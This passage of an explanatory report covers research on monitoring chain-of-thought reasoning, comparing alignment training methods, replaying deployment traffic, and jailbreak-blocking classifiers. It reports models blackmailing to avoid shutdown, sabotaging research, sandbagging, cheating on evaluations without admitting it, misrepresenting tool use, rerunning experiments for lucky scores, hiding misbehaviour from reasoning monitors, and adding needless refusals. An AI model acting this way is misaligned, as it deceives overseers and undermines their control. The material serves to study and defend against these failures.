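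If a model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 50% without it, the hint caused at least 30 of every 80 successes, or 37.5%. A monitor that flags 30% of the successes as caused by the hint scores 0.3 / 0.375 = 0.8. A monitor that flags every success scores 1, the maximum, so testers need to measure false positives separately.

To compare monitors, OpenAI had them all watch the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger models generally made better monitors, and monitors that reasoned did better when they reasoned for longer. In a separate test on o4-mini, longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could see o4-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that did not. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of sycophancy.

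OpenAI also found that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore run a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a larger one with less, and get similar ability and better monitoring at a higher running cost, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions about its behaviour also improved monitoring, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the replies.

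### A correction and later results

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released most of these tests and corrected a flaw in the scoring. For each intervention, OpenAI samples 30 responses with it and 30 without it. The original method kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have an effect. But an intervention that does nothing will seem to have an effect about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

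The new method uses 18 responses from each group to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour problems on which chance had exaggerated the effect. On a test of sandbagging, the correction removed an apparent drop in monitorability late in a model's training. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, leaving too few valid cases to report a score.

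Researchers elsewhere now use the released tests to compare models, and some have also found too few cases of misbehavior. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma, was about as monitorable as the ordinary version, but it never misbehaved on the one public outcome-property test, so a monitor had nothing to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because GLM-5.3-Flash reveals its full chain of thought, which outsiders need to run these tests properly.

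The favourable results from December 2025 may not apply to newer models. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which UK AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated at times and often did not mention it in their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in UK AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

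OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It bases this on two indirect measures: how well a model performs without writing down any reasoning, and its controllability, or how often it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, controllability rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra.

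OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the evaluation. A high controllability score is therefore a reason to retest a monitor, but does not by itself show that the monitor has stopped working. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests of monitorability under ordinary and adversarial conditions, and a good score in one does not guarantee a good score in the other.

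A developer comparing monitors for a new model should include one that reads only the model's reasoning, one that reads only its actions and one that reads both, all set to the same false positive rate. If the reasoning-only monitor gets worse from one model to the next but the actions-only monitor does not, the reasoning has probably become less informative, and using a better model as the monitor may not help.

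## Comparing alignment training methods side by side

Unlike a monitor, an alignment technique produces a new model, so each candidate technique needs its own training run, and the resulting model must be tested from scratch. Two runs of the same technique can also produce different results, so a small gap between two techniques may be due only to chance.

Testers can evaluate a monitor by counting its misses and false alarms, but training can have side effects on any part of a model's behavior. Training a model to be more honest might also make it worse at coding or reluctant to discuss medicine, and testers will miss these changes unless they test for them.

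Training can also lower a model's score on a misbehaviour test while changing little else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example from Anthropic. In an invented scenario that tempts a model to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the scenario called it Claude than when it had another name, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on the name.

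### What a fair comparison needs

All candidates should start from the same model and use the same amount of compute. The baseline should too, because extra training can change a model whatever the training contains. Testers therefore need a copy of the model that gets equally long training without the technique:

effect of the technique = misbehaviour after ordinary training − misbehaviour after equally long training that includes the technique

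The tests should not resemble the training data, since otherwise the model may only have learned to handle the test. Outsiders can't judge whether they do unless the developer explains when it built each test. OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra six days after publishing it, partly to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training.

Testers also have to check whether the model is still useful. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

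Tests for lost ability need enough questions to detect a moderate loss. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes in technical detail Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which AI agents developed training methods against ten alignment failures. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of ability lay entirely below the original model's. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts, so a model could lose about 11 points and the method would still pass.

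The best method for each of the ten failures passed the check, but instruction following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a 3-point drop by the same rule would take roughly 3,000 prompts.

### Anthropic's comparison of training data

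In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues later compared sets of training data that might prevent such behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. These gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Anthropic had finished pretraining the model before publishing the original scenarios, so they were not in its pretraining data.

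The researchers first had Claude generate honeypots similar to those in the test, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted them. Although these cases were close to the test, misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

The researchers then changed how the model wrote the example answers. They instructed it to think carefully about its role, be open about what it was doing and leave final decisions to humans, then removed these instructions before training. The model still resisted, but it now explained why the alternative would be wrong. Training on these transcripts cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

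In the last set, which contained no honeypots, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude wrote an answer, then reviewed and rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

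| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots in which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The training sets differed in size, but this hardly weakens the result, because the smallest set tied for first place. It is less clear why the advice worked. When the researchers left out the final rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, higher than with the plain honeypots. They had improved the honeypot answers in a different way, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of subject and editing. A developer that copied the idea with carelessly written answers might gain almost nothing.

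The large honeypot set and the advice set look equally good in the table. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A developer that had looked only at the honeypots could have adopted a method that improved the honeypot results without reducing misbehaviour more widely, and it could no longer have used the honeypots as a warning sign.

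A released model showed a similar pattern. Anthropic used the honeypot data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from that data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

Later training can undo the effect of an alignment technique, so testers also need to check whether the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues checked this for another technique, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, it reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers then put small models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the models trained on the extra documents still behaved better than those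 without them. But this reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour, so a harder test would be later training that rewards only success at a task, which can teach a model to cheat.

Three honeypots and one assessment also cover only part of what can go wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models, and they warn that other companies may get different results.

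### OpenAI's comparison with equal compute

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has a stronger baseline. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model generate difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation was meant to bring out one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for meeting the criteria.

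Two models started from the same point and used the same compute. One trained only on OpenAI's usual mix of data, and the other trained on that mix with 5% replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built for this purpose, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its improvements were statistically significant on 30 tests, and its declines were significant on three.

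This baseline shows that the gain did not come from extra training, but the conversations themselves could still explain it. To check, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations and rewarded it for general helpfulness. Of ten selected tests, the model rewarded for the traits did significantly better than the baseline on seven, and the model rewarded for helpfulness did so on none. The reward criteria therefore seem to matter more than the choice of conversations.

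Another model's 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These results are good evidence that the training also affects behaviour on unrelated subjects.

One experiment in the study lacks a proper baseline. The researchers trained two models to give bad medical advice and measured how much this affected their behavior more broadly. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model with trait training fell by 0.08, while the other model's fell by 0.36. But the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues note that any long reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

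The 53 tests also provide less evidence than 53 independent tests would. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) found that safety benchmarks overlap heavily and that three factors explain most of the variation among the eight it studied. A technique that improves one such factor will improve many scores at once. The error bars in OpenAI's charts cover variation between test answers but not between repeated training runs.

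Sixteen of the tests use data from real traffic, which makes it harder for a model to recognise them as tests. The model with trait training did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups of tests measure different things, so the use of artificial tests may not fully explain the gap. Still, the smaller figure is probably closer to what a developer's users would notice, and the developer can check this by replaying past conversations with the new model.

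The technique also made the model refuse more often. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Some of the additional refusals may have been justified, but many were probably needless, because ordinary chats contain few requests that a model should refuse. On the alignment tests, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, which could explain part of the model's improvement on those tests. When the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, the new model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 tests. It also did at least as well as the baseline in science, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

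Nobody can tell from these results whether Anthropic's advice data or OpenAI's trait training is better, because the companies used different models and tests. To compare them, a developer would have to train copies of its own model with each method and give them the same tests.

### What a method adds to those already in use

No developer relies on a single alignment technique, so the best candidate is the one that most improves the current combination, which may not be the one that does best alone. Suppose a model with the current training misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 test situations. Technique A alone fails in 50 situations, including 45 of those 100. Technique B alone fails in 200, but these include only 20 of the 100. If the model misbehaves only where both the current training and the new technique fail, adding A leaves 45 failures and adding B leaves 20.

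Techniques don't combine this neatly in practice, because they all change the same model and one can weaken another. So testers have to train one copy with the current methods, one with those methods plus A, and one with those methods plus B. Both companies have done some of this. OpenAI added its conversations to a normal training mix, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their different methods added up.

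Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why it matters whether alignment techniques fail in the same situations. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same situations, in which case nine of them would add no protection.

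They went on to judge seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- developers are unwilling to bear its cost
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
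- a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously elsewhere

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most widely used technique, is vulnerable to all of these except the first and the fourth. The next table shows which of those five weaknesses each of the other techniques avoids, according to Dung and Mai.

| Possible addition to human feedback | Weaknesses it avoids | Costly? |
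|---|---|---|
| AI feedback (a model rates answers using written principles) | None | No |
| Weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | None | No |
| Debate (two models argue in front of a human judge) | Pretended alignment | Unclear |
| Representation engineering (changing how a model represents concepts such as honesty) | Capability jumps, general misbehaviour after narrow training, answers that are hard to judge | No |
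| Iterated amplification (a human splits up tasks for weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results) | All except dangerous behaviour outside training | Yes |
| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals) | All except possibly capability jumps | Yes |

On these judgements, a developer that already uses human feedback gains no new protection from AI feedback or weak-to-strong training, even if either would work well alone. If the developer added debate and representation engineering, the only problem left without protection would be dangerous behaviour outside training. Language models generate both Anthropic's advice data and OpenAI's trait conversations, which are then used in ordinary training, so they may share many of the weaknesses of AI feedback.

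Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of experiments. Their table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, but their text names both as risks. The table's ticks and crosses also cannot show when a technique reduces a problem without removing it. The analysis is more useful for suggesting which combinations of techniques to test than for predicting the results.

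A commenter on *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack* objects that it makes no sense to study whether failures coincide against an intelligent opponent, who can make them coincide. The objection is strong when a capable model is working against its developers, and it is a reason not to multiply the failure rates of separate techniques. It is weaker for accidental failures, and even a clever opponent has an easier job if one trick defeats every technique.

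### Who chooses the candidates

AI agents now produce training methods faster than people can test them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than human researchers to pursue them. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents proposed 1,601 methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. If one person needed a working day to examine each method properly, examining them all would take more than six years.

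Many of these candidates are similar. For instance, 95% of the methods used by agents working on power seeking involved training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. By Dung and Mai's reasoning, a developer learns less from testing ten such methods than from testing a few different kinds.

Each winning method was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their scores upwards. They flagged 39 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. They guarded against lucky scores with a benchmark hidden from the agents, on which the top method for each failure still beat the untrained model. A developer should also retrain any winner several times before giving it a full trial.

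These results come mostly from small open models, but agents can also work on larger ones. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. With the best set, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had used the same kind of audit to choose that set, so the 65% may be inflated.

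If there are too many candidates to test, someone has to choose among them, and models are not yet good at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

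The benchmark is small and may underrate both the researchers and the model. A reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. However, other studies have similar findings. *rTaste* (2026) found no evidence that agents do better by choosing among their own proposed experiments than by taking the first one they wrote. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with published human papers. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a proposal that reads well may still be unlikely to succeed.

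People are not reliable judges either. The 77% applies only to pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed their views, and 68% after discussion when counting only confident judgements. Researchers also struggle to follow what agents have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output. Researchers often drew wrong conclusions from this output.

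*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that such mistakes could lead developers to believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same errors, so having more of them agree adds little assurance.

Developers can let agents propose methods and run the first offline tests, because measured results on hidden cases are harder to fake than a persuasive proposal. People should decide which of the methods that pass enter a full trial. At least two reviewers should score the candidates separately and then discuss their differences, and one should know which failures the current methods do not cover. The reviewers will need a short, standard description of each method. Chen and colleagues had their agents write one before training and froze it, so that nobody could adjust the explanation to fit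 the result. Admitting a few rejected candidates at random would also help, since a developer that never tests them cannot learn how often it was wrong to reject them.

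## Trials on real traffic without affecting users

After reviewers choose a training method or a monitor for a full trial, the developer needs to see how it performs on requests from real users. The developer can do this in two ways without affecting users. In replay, a new version of a model responds to past conversations, and users never see the responses. In shadow deployment, a monitor scores live traffic, but its scores have no effect.

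Shadow deployment suits monitors because a monitor can run alongside the service and score whatever the current model writes. Replay suits alignment techniques, but it usually stops after a single answer. A retrained model writes different answers, and users can't reply to answers they never see.

### How replay works

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

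1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, have a language model grade every answer, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
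5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The researchers applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using four models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Some involved forbidden content, such as hate speech, and others dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results.

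The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during this period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. When they later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, the automated search found this "calculator hacking", so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. They acknowledge that finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the automated search works.

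Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as real use or tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

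The researchers registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. They filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed the second on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the second set, which they filed when the model was already in use. The forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective.

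The simplest baseline is to assume that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than this baseline on average. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The researchers could identify those 11 only after the release, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

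The simulation made better predictions than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation's greater accuracy on large changes is fairly good news for testing alignment techniques, because a technique worth adopting should produce a large change.

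### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed since the developer collected the old conversations, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own time in service. The total error is then the product of two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate / real rate)

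The first factor on the right reflects the change in requests, and the second reflects the flaws in the simulation. The two can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 10, self-replay gives 5, and the forecast from older conversations is 8. The factors are 1.6 and 0.5, and their product is 0.8, so the forecast is only 20% too low even though self-replay gives half the real rate.

Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. Without those flaws, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main flaw was generating the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Changes in users' requests are harder to correct for, although using the most recent conversations may help.

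Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The variation is still a reason not to judge an alignment technique by comparing live traffic before and after its adoption, since an ordinary fluctuation could look like an effect of the technique. A replay can instead give both versions of the model the same requests.

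### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an untested model act on real systems could cause the damage the trial is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the replies an agent would get from its tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

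The imitation became much more realistic when the second model could see the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up replies to past commands, and read network services without changing anything. The researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these abilities and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

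This result shows only that one judge, built on GPT-5.4, could not tell the difference. In a second, more convincing check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks and misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and it can give such a warning before employees start using a new model.

### Using replay to compare training methods

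Replay could also compare alignment techniques. This is an inference from how Deployment Simulation works, as no published study appears to have used it for this purpose. Two copies of a model, one trained with the candidate technique and one without, would answer the same past conversations, and the same grader would check their answers. If a flaw in the simulation halved both models' measured rates of unwanted behavior, the ratio between them would still be right. The comparison may therefore be more reliable than the forecast for either model, unless the flaw affects one model more than the other.

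OpenAI has come close to this kind of trial with the real-traffic tests in its study of trait training. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models differ in far more than one technique, so the result cannot be attributed to any one change.

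The number of flags also depends on what the grader can see. According to the system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the grader relied on that reasoning, it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critic calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". A technique that taught a model to hide its misbehaviour would look like a success, so testers should also grade the model's actions without its reasoning.

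Such a comparison needs many conversations, because most of these behaviours are rare. Suppose a technique cuts a behaviour from 10 to 5 cases per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 100,000 conversations, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. With 500,000, testers would expect 50 cases without the technique and 25 with it, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

### How many conversations a rare failure takes

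The 3/n rule for false positive rates also applies to rare misbehaviour. If a behaviour occurs at rate r, the chance of not seeing it in n independent conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To rule out a rate above 1 in 200,000, a tester needs about 600,000 conversations without a case, assuming the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the tester needs about 1.2 million.

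OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a behaviour with that rate would appear once on average, and 37% of such samples would not contain it.

Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. For a single known behaviour, the same number of conversations with no instance of it would rule out a rate above about 1 in 233,000.

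The worst failures may be so rare that a trial on replayed conversations would probably miss them. A failure that occurs once in ten million answers has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. But if a service gives a billion answers a day, the same failure will happen about 100 times daily.

Researchers are looking for ways to measure such rates with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes one based on importance sampling. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then give each harmful answer a weight:

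weight = (probability of the answer from the real model) / (probability of the answer from the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all samples estimates how often the real model gives harmful answers.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* presents a related method for a small model, Qwen 3 4B. A commenter objects that the unsafe version may fail differently from the real model. For example, the estimate will be wrong if the unsafe version has learned to use one insult and the real model would use another. Better sampling also cannot help with dangerous situations that are missing from the conversations, so developers still need people to search deliberately for rare failures.

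### Privacy and a public substitute

Replay uses people's private conversations. For its ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and identifying information before the analysis, and the researchers published only overall rates.

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They exclude temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, Codex, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Such a trial could therefore fail to detect that an alignment technique made a model worse at handling business documents.

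Outsiders generally have no access to this traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, according to Williams and colleagues, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

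WildChat is a much poorer guide to how models use tools. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

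These errors are small enough that an outside researcher can use WildChat to check whether an alignment technique greatly changes an open model's behaviour in ordinary chats. WildChat is little help for testing techniques aimed at coding agents.

### How shadow deployment works

A shadow trial of a monitor can run as follows:

1. Testers set the monitor's threshold on separate data, so that the expected number of flags fits the review budget.
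2. The monitor scores each live exchange and records what it would have done, while users get their usual answers.
3. Reviewers read a sample of the flagged exchanges to see how many are false alarms.
4. Engineers measure the computing cost and any delay.
5. If the team changes the monitor, it starts counting again.

The trial gives a good estimate of the false positive rate but much less information about misses. Suppose 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful and the monitor misses 10% of those. Then about 1 in 100,000 unflagged exchanges is a miss, and reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged exchanges for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Developers therefore measure misses separately, with planted cases or with people who try to get past the monitor.

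Reviewers can work faster if the monitor has to quote its evidence. In its first week, Wu's monitor wrongly reported that a document was cut short, because the language model that gave the second opinion had seen only the beginning and end. The software now discards any report whose quoted evidence does not appear word for word in the text. However, 16 of 24 past incidents in Wu's system produced no text that such a monitor could read, so a shadow trial that raises no alerts cannot show whether failures like these occurred.

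### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that block jailbreaks aimed at getting help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on conversations that a language model wrote to match a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier reads the request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

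The researchers first paid outsiders to attack a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

A second version, built from a smaller model, raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The researchers measured refusals on a random sample of 5,000 stored conversations, and neither figure came from a shadow deployment. The increase amounts to 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

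The 0.38-point figure also comes from a different system than the one the paid participants attacked. This second version covered only chemical weapons, and it blocked about 95% of the automated attacks the researchers used to test it. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. A developer who read only the headline results could easily believe one system had achieved both the strong protection and the low refusal rate.

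### Constitutional Classifiers++

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported on three further designs. They count a serious weakness whenever an attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They present their tests in this order:

1. Paid attackers tried an updated copy of the first system and found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries.
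2. They tried an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, and found 2 in about 226,000 queries.
3. They tried a two-stage cascade of classifiers and found 5 in about 569,000 queries.
4. The researchers compared probes with classifiers offline, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks.
5. The final system, a cascade that starts with a probe, ran in shadow on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.
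6. Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found 1 serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, updated | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

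The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic in the shadow deployment, and its probe passed about 5.5% on to the more expensive classifier. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, an intermediate Anthropic design. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the updated first system.

The refusal rates may not all come from the same kind of trial. According to the main text, the fourth system's rate of 0.05% comes from the shadow deployment, but according to a chart caption in the appendix, the rates for all four systems come from the first week of live use. The first three rates therefore seem to come from live use, and the fourth could come from either. A month in shadow and a week of live use are not fully comparable, because users can react to a live system.

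The clearest gain is in cost. The drop in refusal rate that the paper highlights, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the progress. The older figure came from a small sample and a system with different models, topics and thresholds. In the newer comparison, the updated first system already refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Participants found too few serious weaknesses to show that the final system is the hardest to break. They found one in 198,000 attempts, and would have found between one and two on average if the system were as weak as the two-stage cascade. The rewards and some of the target questions also changed between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme later broke the two-stage cascade more thoroughly than any paid participant had.

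The flag rate is probably much more precise, since a month of Claude's traffic contains a very large number of exchanges. But Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were real attacks, so the 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic the system would have blocked by mistake.

### When users and attackers react

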